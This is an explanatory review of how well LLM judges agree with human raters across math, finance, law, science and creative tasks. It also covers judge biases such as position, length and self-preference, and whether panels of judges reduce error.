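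The results also partly support using a strong judge. On an ordinary test of instruction following, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 and Mixtral 8x7B had 0.54. On a version designed to mislead judges, GPT-4o's kappa fell to 0.58 and Mixtral's to 0.06. Asking the models to reason first or showing them examples did not reliably improve agreement.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Judging correctness is a special case because the judge needs to know the right answer or be able to work it out. In the math test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 failed as a judge in 14 of 20 cases without a reference answer and in 3 of 20 with one, even though it could often solve the problems itself. A judge that can't solve the problems is less able to tell whether an answer is correct.

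*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions from business and finance. Professionals wrote 80 two-part conversations and a reference answer for each of the 160 questions, which took about an hour per question. One question is what a two-year telephone lease costs a company in its first nine months. The payments total $21,000, and the accounting rule is to spread them evenly over the lease, at $10,500 a year, so nine months cost $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 by then, and a judge that doesn't apply this rule could easily accept $3,000 as the answer.

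Krumdick and colleagues added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-bench, and six models answered all 200 questions. Three experts marked each of the 1,200 answers, failing any that contained an error. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. The experts had already marked these models' own answers, so the researchers could compare how each judge graded on questions it had answered correctly and on questions it had got wrong.

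Each judge graded the answers with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table shows four of the judges' kappa with the experts in single-answer grading.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
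| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong. Giving them their own answers as references hardly helped, since a judge that compares an answer with its own mistake will tend to reject correct answers and accept the same mistake. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had got wrong was 0.30 without a reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.83 with a human reference.

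GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and on the rest its grading without a reference answer was close to useless. Its overall agreement rate would not show this, and neither would chat votes, since voters often miss factual errors. A good reference also helped more than a better judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that the small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with human references than GPT-4o could without them.

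The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.69 when they were given human-written references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's expert-verified answers, 0.46 without a reference, and 0.21 when given references that people had deliberately made wrong. Having experts check a model's answers is therefore a reasonable way to save time, but skipping the check is risky. When the researchers reviewed the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the MT-bench questions, they found 15 with a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. MT-bench gives these references to its judges by default.

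Newer models could probably answer many more of these questions and so grade the answers better. But the same problem is likely to arise with any question too hard for the judge.

### Scientific laws

A judge can also grade well on tasks it does poorly itself, if the evaluator breaks the grading into easier steps. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to find formulas that explain scientific data. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, came second to last when it attempted the same tasks, though with less reasoning effort than it used as a judge.

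Five experts checked 135 of the judge's verdicts on whether a formula was scientifically valid and 135 on whether it had the right structure. Kappa between the judge and the majority of the experts was 0.82 for validity and 0.84 for structure, though the figure for structure counts near misses as partial agreement. GPT-4.1, which judged whether models had reproduced published formulas from memory, had a kappa of 0.77. All three figures were within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

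The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, assessed each formula's validity and structure rather than deciding whether it was good science overall. For validity, each problem came with a fixed list of requirements from the scientific literature, for example that the result must never be negative or must rise with a certain input. The judge could run the formula on test inputs and mark each requirement as met or not met. This can expose formulas that fit the data well but make no physical sense, such as a nuclear physics formula with a resonance peak that doesn't exist. For structure, the judge compared each formula with the hidden one that had generated the data, so it always had a correct reference.

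### Three legal tasks

Legal analysis is harder to reduce to such checks, and the results are more mixed. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to grade written solutions to German law exam cases. The judge saw a reference solution and scored ten criteria, such as whether the answer had found the relevant legal issues and applied each rule to the facts. To test the judge, reviewers graded 45 solutions without knowing who had written them, and each solution received three reviews. People had written 15 of the solutions alone and 15 with AI help, and LLMs had written the other 15.

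The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60. On average it was as strict as the reviewers, but its scores typically differed from their average by about 11 points out of 100. That is a large error, though the reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same solution differed by 24 points on average. German law exams are hard to grade consistently. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams, and the gap between the highest and lowest marks for an exam averaged 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

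On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the alternative annotator test, each matching three of the five reviewers. The other four judges failed, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On LLM-written solutions, where the task author's grade was the standard, GPT-5.4-mini matched none of the reviewers. All six judges did worse on LLM-written solutions, which are what the benchmark is meant to grade.

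Even a good judge could easily fail this test, because it uses far too few reviews of LLM-written solutions. Three reviews of each of the 15 solutions make 45, or about nine per reviewer. The passes are equally uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate on human-written solutions runs from 0.15 to 0.95. BenGER is therefore good evidence that the judge's scores track expert grades, but weak evidence on whether the judge can replace an expert.

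GPT-4o, the judge that led JUDGE-BENCH, did badly on a task in Chinese criminal law. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B list the facts in each case that should affect the sentence, such as the amount stolen or a confession. Three legal experts and three LLM judges then rated the lists for 200 cases. The Spearman correlation between each judge's ratings and the experts' combined ratings was 0.55 for Qwen3-32B, 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.32 for GPT-4o.

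With 200 cases, the gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was trained on less Chinese legal text, but they did not test this. Qwen3-32B may have scored the lists higher because a related model wrote them, but that model wrote every list, so any bonus would have applied to all of them and wouldn't by itself explain Qwen3-32B's lead.

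Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found the lowest agreement of the three. They had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. For 22 cases, three senior law students compared its analyses with the court's reasoning and scored how fully GPT-5.4 had covered each of four legal steps, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three LLM judges did the same. The judges' scores correlated with the students' average at 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7.

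The judges agreed with each other far more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. Raina and colleagues concluded that the judges were consistent but could not replace human raters. However, the students' scores were mostly 4 or 5 and were within one point of each other 87% of the time. The analyses all came from one model, so there may have been few differences in quality to detect. The clearest difference was between the three prompts, which students and judges ranked in the same order.

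### Creative and persuasive writing

Creative work usually has no correct reference answer, and people's tastes differ. In *Creativity Benchmark*, 678 marketing professionals made 11,012 comparisons between ideas from 16 models. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs, each with three prompts. Across these judges and prompts and three kinds of marketing idea, the 27 correlations between a judge's ranking of the models and the human ranking ranged from 0.04 to 0.63.

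Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest correlation in seven of the nine combinations of prompt and idea type, but the prompt could matter as much as the judge. Changing the prompt raised GPT-4o's correlation on short consumer insights from 0.17 to 0.52. The judges often placed OpenAI's o3 near the top, perhaps because its ideas were clear and well structured, but the professionals placed it near the middle.

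The human ranking was uncertain because the professionals only slightly preferred some models to others. The highest-rated model would beat the lowest in only 61% of comparisons, and most head-to-head win rates were between 45% and 55%. Each kind of idea had about 3,700 comparisons, or some 460 per model, so each model's win rate had a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Even an excellent judge might therefore not have reproduced the order.

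*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful comparison, because one judge graded three tasks that leave different amounts of room for taste. Participants worked with a chatbot to recreate a target image, write an outreach message for a sales job and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results on a rubric, and three people used the same rubric to score 54 results per task. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the human average was 0.58 for images, 0.17 for messages and 0.16 for acronyms.

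In the image task, the judge could compare each result with a target. For the acronyms, GPT-5 had no target and had to decide how funny an answer like "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" is. A detailed rubric with four criteria did not make up for the missing target.

### Comparing the judge with one more person

Morabito and colleagues argued that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, because the average correlation across the three tasks was 0.30 in both cases. But they compared GPT-5 with the average of three people's ratings, and the people only with each other, which favours GPT-5.

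A fairer question is how well a fourth person would have agreed with that average. If any two people's scores have a correlation of $r$ and a similar spread, a new person's correlation with the average of $k$ others should be

$$r_{\text{new}} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

For the outreach messages, $r$ was 0.28 and $k$ is 3, so a fourth person should reach a correlation of about 0.39. For each task, the table gives this estimate and the correlation of the best judge, or of the main judge where a study had only one.

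| Task | Between two people | A fourth person with the average | LLM judge with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| German law exams | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Chinese sentencing factors | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Recreating an image | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Outreach messages | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Human rights analyses | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

(These are rough estimates. The German figure comes from the reviewers' published ICC of 0.84, on the assumption that it describes the average of three reviews. The Chinese experts' ratings were combined by majority or median instead of an average. The human rights figure uses alpha in place of a correlation.)

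By this standard, GPT-5 did slightly better than a fourth person on images and about half as well as one on messages and acronyms. With 54 results per task, each of GPT-5's correlations is uncertain by at least 0.2 in either direction, so the two shortfalls could be due to chance. But the similar averages hid one good result and two poor ones.

The human rights study looks less like a failure of the judges. Its best judge agreed with the students' average more than a fourth student probably would have, and its weakest did about as well as one. Differences in strictness also lower alpha, so the students' scores may be more closely correlated than their alpha of 0.09 suggests. If their correlation were 0.2, a fourth student's scores would correlate with the average at about 0.29, which is within the range of the three judges. The study therefore doesn't show that the judges were worse than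 people, but the students' scores covered too narrow a range, and agreed too little, to show whether any judge was good.

The successes and failures also differ in how the evaluators set up the grading. In the scientific and German studies, the judge had a fixed list of criteria and, for most verdicts, a correct reference to compare the answer with. The German solutions also came from weak and strong models, unaided students and people with AI help, and this wide range in quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. The human rights judges also had a reference, the court's own reasoning, but nearly all the answers were fairly good. An evaluator grading similar answers from several strong models can expect lower agreement than the German study found, even with the same judge and a careful rubric.

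### How Anthropic chose a judge for Bloom

Chat votes don't measure behaviours such as flattery or sabotage, so Anthropic tested 11 candidate judges for the Bloom tool on 40 hand-labelled transcripts. The Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, followed by 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5 reached 0.47 and o4-mini 0.27. The tool's technical report, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), also describes Bloom's agreement with the hand labels as strong.

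GPT-OSS 120B came last, with 0.23, even though it reproduced the Chatbot Arena ranking better than four other open models in tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The two studies compared it with different models, but its good result on chat did not carry over to judging these transcripts.

Forty items is a normal size for such a check. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide for developers, recommends 30 to 50 hand-rated examples. To see how uncertain the resulting correlation is, an evaluator can convert it to a scale on which the error is roughly constant:

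$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad \text{95\% margin} = \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With $n = 40$, the margin is 0.32. Opus 4.1's unrounded correlation of 0.856 gives $z = 1.28$, so the interval runs from 0.96 to 1.60, which converts back to correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. For Sonnet 4.5, the interval is 0.57 to 0.86. The true intervals are probably a little wider, because the formula is for Pearson's correlation. With 200 transcripts, the interval for Opus 4.1 would be about 0.81 to 0.89.

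The two judges may still differ in quality even though their intervals overlap. Both scored the same 40 transcripts, and their scores had a correlation of 0.85, so an unusual transcript would tend to affect both. A test that accounts for this puts the gap at about 2.2 standard errors. If Anthropic had chosen these two judges in advance, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But it picked the best of 11, which makes it more likely that luck contributed to the top result. Opus 4.1 was almost certainly a better judge of these behaviours than GPT-5 and probably better than Sonnet 4.5.

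The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, so the overall correlation could be high even if the judge does badly on one behaviour. A high correlation would not rule out self-preference when Opus 4.1 grades other Claude models. An evaluator who wants to use Bloom to measure sabotage, for example, should label several dozen more sabotage transcripts before relying on the default judge.

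## Biases of a single judge and whether a panel removes them

A judge's random errors largely cancel out over many answers, but its biases do not, because they push a model's score the same way every time. If a judge adds a constant amount $b$ to a model's scores, and its random errors have a typical size of $\sigma$, the average score over $n$ answers has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

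More answers reduce only the second term, so a large test can name the wrong winner with more confidence than a small one.

A bias does this damage only if it consistently favors or penalizes a particular model. Evaluators can shuffle the order of answers so that position bias doesn't favor one model, but a judge that prefers long answers or models from its own company will favor the same models in every comparison.

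### Position bias

To test for position bias, an evaluator shows the judge the same two answers in both orders and counts how often the verdict stays the same. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same MT-bench question, so the answers in each pair were usually about equally good.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Picked the first answer both times | Picked the second answer both times |
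|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

This test is hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart, but a judge without position bias would still call a tie or pick each position about equally often. Claude-v1 was inconsistent partly because it favored the answer labeled "Assistant A", and its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each call about four times as expensive.

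Newer judges are less sensitive to the order of the answers, though some still do poorly. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Swapping the two answers changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% for four MiniMax M2 releases. Among the eight, the more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often.

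*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in four older families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. On ordinary chat prompts, these judges picked the first answer 78% of the time, and 55% of their verdicts reversed when the order of the answers changed (79% for Gemma).

Indecision alone cannot produce a reversal rate above 50%. Suppose an undecided judge picks answer A with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order. Its verdicts in the two orders conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. A higher rate means that the answers' positions are influencing the judge.

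The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. The evaluator can also randomise the order and judge each pair once, which needs half as many judgments and works well when there are many questions. Telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), all nine judges tested on answer pairs leaned towards the first answer despite such an instruction.

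Judging each pair of answers in both orders stops position bias from favouring any model, but it doesn't show which answer the judge would have preferred without the bias. Pairs whose verdict changes with the order count as ties, which pull win rates towards 50%, as a lenient judge's near-ties do. The evaluator therefore needs more questions to detect the same ranking.

### Length and formatting

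A longer answer may be better because it contains more, so a test for length bias has to add words without adding content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. Yang and colleagues used a similar test with a fixed piece of harmless filler text. Their measure of length bias was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

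Length also matters a lot in ordinary grading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places higher. In simulated conversations with patients, where the judges saw four to eight turns, the difference was almost three places.

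Not all of this is bias, because completeness was one of the five grading criteria, and longer medical answers may well be more complete. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers were paired with unrelated questions.

The main remedy is Arena-Hard's adjustment of the ratings for length and formatting. Li and colleagues tested it by trying to inflate Llama 3.1 70B's score, telling the model to answer in more detail. Without the adjustment, this raised its score with GPT-4-Turbo as judge from 44.5 to 53.5. With it, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary version 41.7, so asking for more detail no longer raised the score.

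The adjustment can also go too far. A version of the same model with more markdown formatting scored about the same as the ordinary version before the adjustment (44.9 against 44.5) but 7 points lower after it. GPT-4-Turbo had barely rewarded the extra formatting, but the adjustment still deducted points for it, perhaps because it estimates a single effect for all models. The adjustment will also penalise a model whose answers are longer because they are more thorough. An evaluator can report scores with and without the adjustment, and treat a ranking that depends on it as unsettled.

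### Separating self-preference from better answers

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that prefers its own answers may have written the best ones. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human raters gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so they drew no conclusion about self-preference.

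A judge may score its own answers differently from other models' answers because of bias or because the answers differ in quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared these scores for ten recent judges. GPT-5.5 gave its own outputs an average of 5.78 and those of others 4.92, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave its own 3.75 and those of others 4.65. The same figures would also appear if GPT-5.5 wrote better answers than the other models and the Qwen model wrote worse ones. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for differences in answer quality.

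A better method keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. Awuni and colleagues compared answers from four model families in pairs, and measured the share of comparisons $P_{jc}$ in which a judge from family $j$ supported an answer from family $c$. They split it into

$$P_{jc} = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the general strength of family $c$'s answers and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support from this particular judge. Comparing one judge's support for different families mixes up the two terms. Comparing different judges' support for the same family cancels $b_c$ and leaves the bias.

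The Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family's answers by about 8 points. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the other three judges. The Yi judge supported Yi's answers just under 50% of the time, compared with 42% for the other three, so its bias is visible only in the comparison. The average preference for a judge's own family was 6.7 points over the four families, and human labels for a subset of the pairs gave no sign that better answers explained it. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.1 points.

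No judge in this study graded its own answers, so the bias extends to related models. Familiarity probably explains much of it. On average, the judges assigned about twice as much probability to a word or word fragment in a related model's answer as to one in an unrelated model's. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured bias toward related models by 61%.

Ansari and colleagues applied the same principle to rankings. For each model, they compared the place that it gave its own answer with the average place that the other seven judges gave the same answer. The table shows average places, with 1 the best and 8 the worst. (The places follow from the published win rates and differences.)

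| Model | Place from the other judges | Place from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99% of the competing answers, but most of that was deserved, since the other judges also put it near the top. The two GPT models show a much larger bias toward their own answers. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the only judge, Terra would have ranked first, although the eight judges together put Claude Opus 5 first by a wide margin.

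Raw scores alone would not have revealed Terra's bias toward its own answers. On the five-point rubric, it scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, probably because it is strict with everyone, but it ranked them above 94% of competing answers.

The study does not show that the other judges were right, because the doctors' review of the answers was unfinished. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers may be partly justified if it writes and grades by the same standards and those standards are good. But an evaluator cannot assume this about the default judge.

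### How much of it is the judge's uncertainty

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used math, coding and multiple-choice questions with known answers to separate justified votes for a judge's own answers from unjustified ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three outside models as the standard for open-ended tasks, but acknowledged that stronger models might have been more reliable. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argued that such tests still count some of these mistakes as self-preference.

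They added a control. On a question that the judge had got wrong, they measured how likely it was to vote for its own wrong answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

$$\Delta = P(\text{votes for its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's wrong answer})$$

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the earlier experiments remained. On a set of math problems, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33% of the time, and for other models' wrong answers 5 percentage points more often. Some larger models kept a clear bias on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen2.5 72B by 19, although each figure comes from fewer than 60 questions.

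Uncertainty could also explain some of the small biases in the medical study. A judge that ranked answers at random would give every answer an average rank of 4.5. A poor judge will therefore tend to move its own weak answers up towards the middle, which looks like self-preference. This might explain the results for the two Qwen models, whose answers moved from 7.0 to 6.7 and from 6.6 to 5.9, but it cannot explain the result for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose answers moved away from the middle, from 3.7 to 1.4.

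The judges in the control experiment were mostly older models such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, so its 10.4% is not an estimate for current models. Together, the studies suggest that self-preference is real, that older tests exaggerated it, and that it differs greatly between judges.

### Remedies for self-preference

Hiding the models' names does not remove the bias. The judges in the medical study ranked anonymous answers, and the average difference was 1.24 places. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, it fell slightly to 1.15. When they dropped the five criteria and asked for an overall ranking, the difference was 1.26.

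A detailed marking scheme may do more to reduce bias. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on Brazilian judicial exams, whose official rubrics state how many points each element earns. Each of four frontier judges scored its own answers between 0.29 points lower and 0.62 points higher, out of ten, than the other three judges did. The 0.62 figure was for Gemini 3 Pro, which was generally lenient and also gave most of the other models their highest scores. However, Ansari and colleagues cite earlier research in which self-preference persisted even with yes-or-no rubrics.

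The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a family that has no model in the test. Even then, the judge may favour models trained on its outputs. Awuni and colleagues mention this risk, which is known as preference leakage. For example, a GPT judge might favour a small open model trained on GPT answers, even though the model's name doesn't mention GPT.

Links between models are often hard to trace. For example, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the Decider, a grading model from Perplexity. The Decider is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, but its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of the data. An evaluator who wanted a judge unrelated to OpenAI could easily overlook this.

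### The case for a panel

A panel might average out biases that differ between judges. Li and colleagues tried this on Arena-Hard by combining GPT-4-Turbo, which slightly favoured GPT models over Claude models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The combination reduced this bias. Its agreement with the human ranking, taking confidence intervals into account, was 91.5%, compared with 90.9% for GPT-4-Turbo alone, a difference of about one of the 190 pairs of models. Its Spearman correlation was 96.5%, compared with 95.2% for Gemini alone, and its Brier score was no better than Gemini's.

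Verga and colleagues made a stronger case for panels in 2024. According to Kohli, their panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. The theory behind panels is much older. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote is right 94% of the time.

The trouble is that LLM judges tend to make the same errors. Let $r$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that the judges always err together. The variance of the average of $K$ votes is then

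$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\,\bigl(1+(K-1)r\bigr)$$

For independent votes the bracket would be 1. The $K$ votes therefore carry only as much information as

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}$$

independent ones. Five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are worth $5/3.8 = 1.3$ votes. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because $K_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is 1.4 here.

The same correlation removes most of the benefit of a majority vote. Yang and colleagues model it by giving each question its own probability of being judged correctly. When $r$ is high, most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so asking again usually produces the same verdict. With an average accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.7, their model predicts that a majority of five is right 81% of the time, compared with 94% if the verdicts were independent.

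### The jury experiments of 2026

Yang and colleagues tested this model, which allows for correlation between votes, on juries of repeated runs of one judge. On LLMBar, the errors of different runs had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions that assumed independent votes had a median error of 7.8 percentage points, while the model was off by less than one. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent votes would have.

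Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority of 100 human labels counted as the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared open-weight and frontier judges on pairs of answers with trusted labels. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping data. The table shows the results for these panels.

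| Panel | Votes | Average error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

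Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE*, however, found lower correlations between families (0.34) than within them (0.53), so adding a new family helped more there than adding a new prompt.

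The errors of frontier judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, which is why the mixed panel in the table has the most independent votes. But the small models also make more errors. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, a majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. Each of the three alone was already right 91% to 93% of the time.

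Kohli's panel also gained little or nothing over its best member.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Answer pairs (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Weighting judges by accuracy barely helped. On MNLI, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, because Gemini's errors resembled those of other members and gave their shared mistakes extra votes.

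Comparing the panel with the best single judge is slightly unfair to the panel, since an evaluator needs human labels to know which judge is best. On MNLI, the panel beat the nine judges' average accuracy (about 67.5%) by more than 4 points and beat GPT-4o (64.6%), once a common default judge, by 7. This helps reconcile the results with the 2024 case for panels, which, according to Kohli, compared panels with an average judge. Panels do sometimes beat their best member, as in *SynthAVE*, where the 21 combinations together did better than any one of them.

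### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement among LLM judges, which evaluators often take as a sign that the judges are right, can exceed their agreement with people. Rao and Callison-Burch found this on all seven sets of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers they tested, which people had rated on ordered scales. Their judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts. For one set of chatbot answers, the average weighted kappa (which penalises large disagreements more than small ones) was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

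The three LLM judges also shared Jev's errors. On the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, they repeated its mistake 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A typical jury of these judges was never significantly more accurate than its best member.

Some of these shared "errors" may come from the grading instructions. Jev and the LLM judges gave lower ratings than people on most of the seven sets, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Adding judges would not fix this, but clearer criteria might.

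In the Brazilian exam study, four judges ranked the 23 models almost identically, and removing any one judge moved no model by more than two places. One judge would have produced nearly the same ranking as all four. But no human expert checked the scores, so the judges could still have shared a preference for formal prose or missed the same legal mistakes.

A panel can even outvote the one judge that is right. In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding expert and two general-purpose judges comparing two programs, one correct but tersely explained, the other polished but with a fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct program 62% of the time, and each of the others prefers it only 15% of the time. Averaged over the three judges, the correct program wins 31% of comparisons, and collecting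 more comparisons only makes the wrong result more certain. Yu and colleagues propose estimating each judge's own ranking alongside the shared one, so that the evaluator can at least see the disagreement.

### When a panel is worth its cost

If the aim is only to reduce random error, adding questions works better than adding judges. Grading 500 questions with three frontier judges takes 1,500 verdicts, but because the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.56, this reduces random error only about as much as grading 700 questions once. Grading 1,500 different questions with one judge would give twice as much information for the same number of verdicts. This advantage may not hold when questions or answers are expensive to produce, as with long research reports.

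The better reason to use a panel is to reduce biases that its members do not share. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answers almost three places higher than the other judges do. In a panel with two unbiased judges, that advantage would shrink to about one place. A preference for long answers would remain, because most judges have it. A panel of GPT, Claude and Gemini judges may also favour all three companies' models over everyone else's, so a single good judge that is not among the models being tested can be cheaper and fairer.

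A panel also makes sense when the evaluator has no human labels and cannot tell which judge is best. Several cheap models may cost less than one expensive default and reduce the risk of relying on a poor judge. Once there are enough labels to identify a clearly better judge, a panel is worth its cost only if it outperforms that judge. Repeated runs of the same model are rarely worth paying for.

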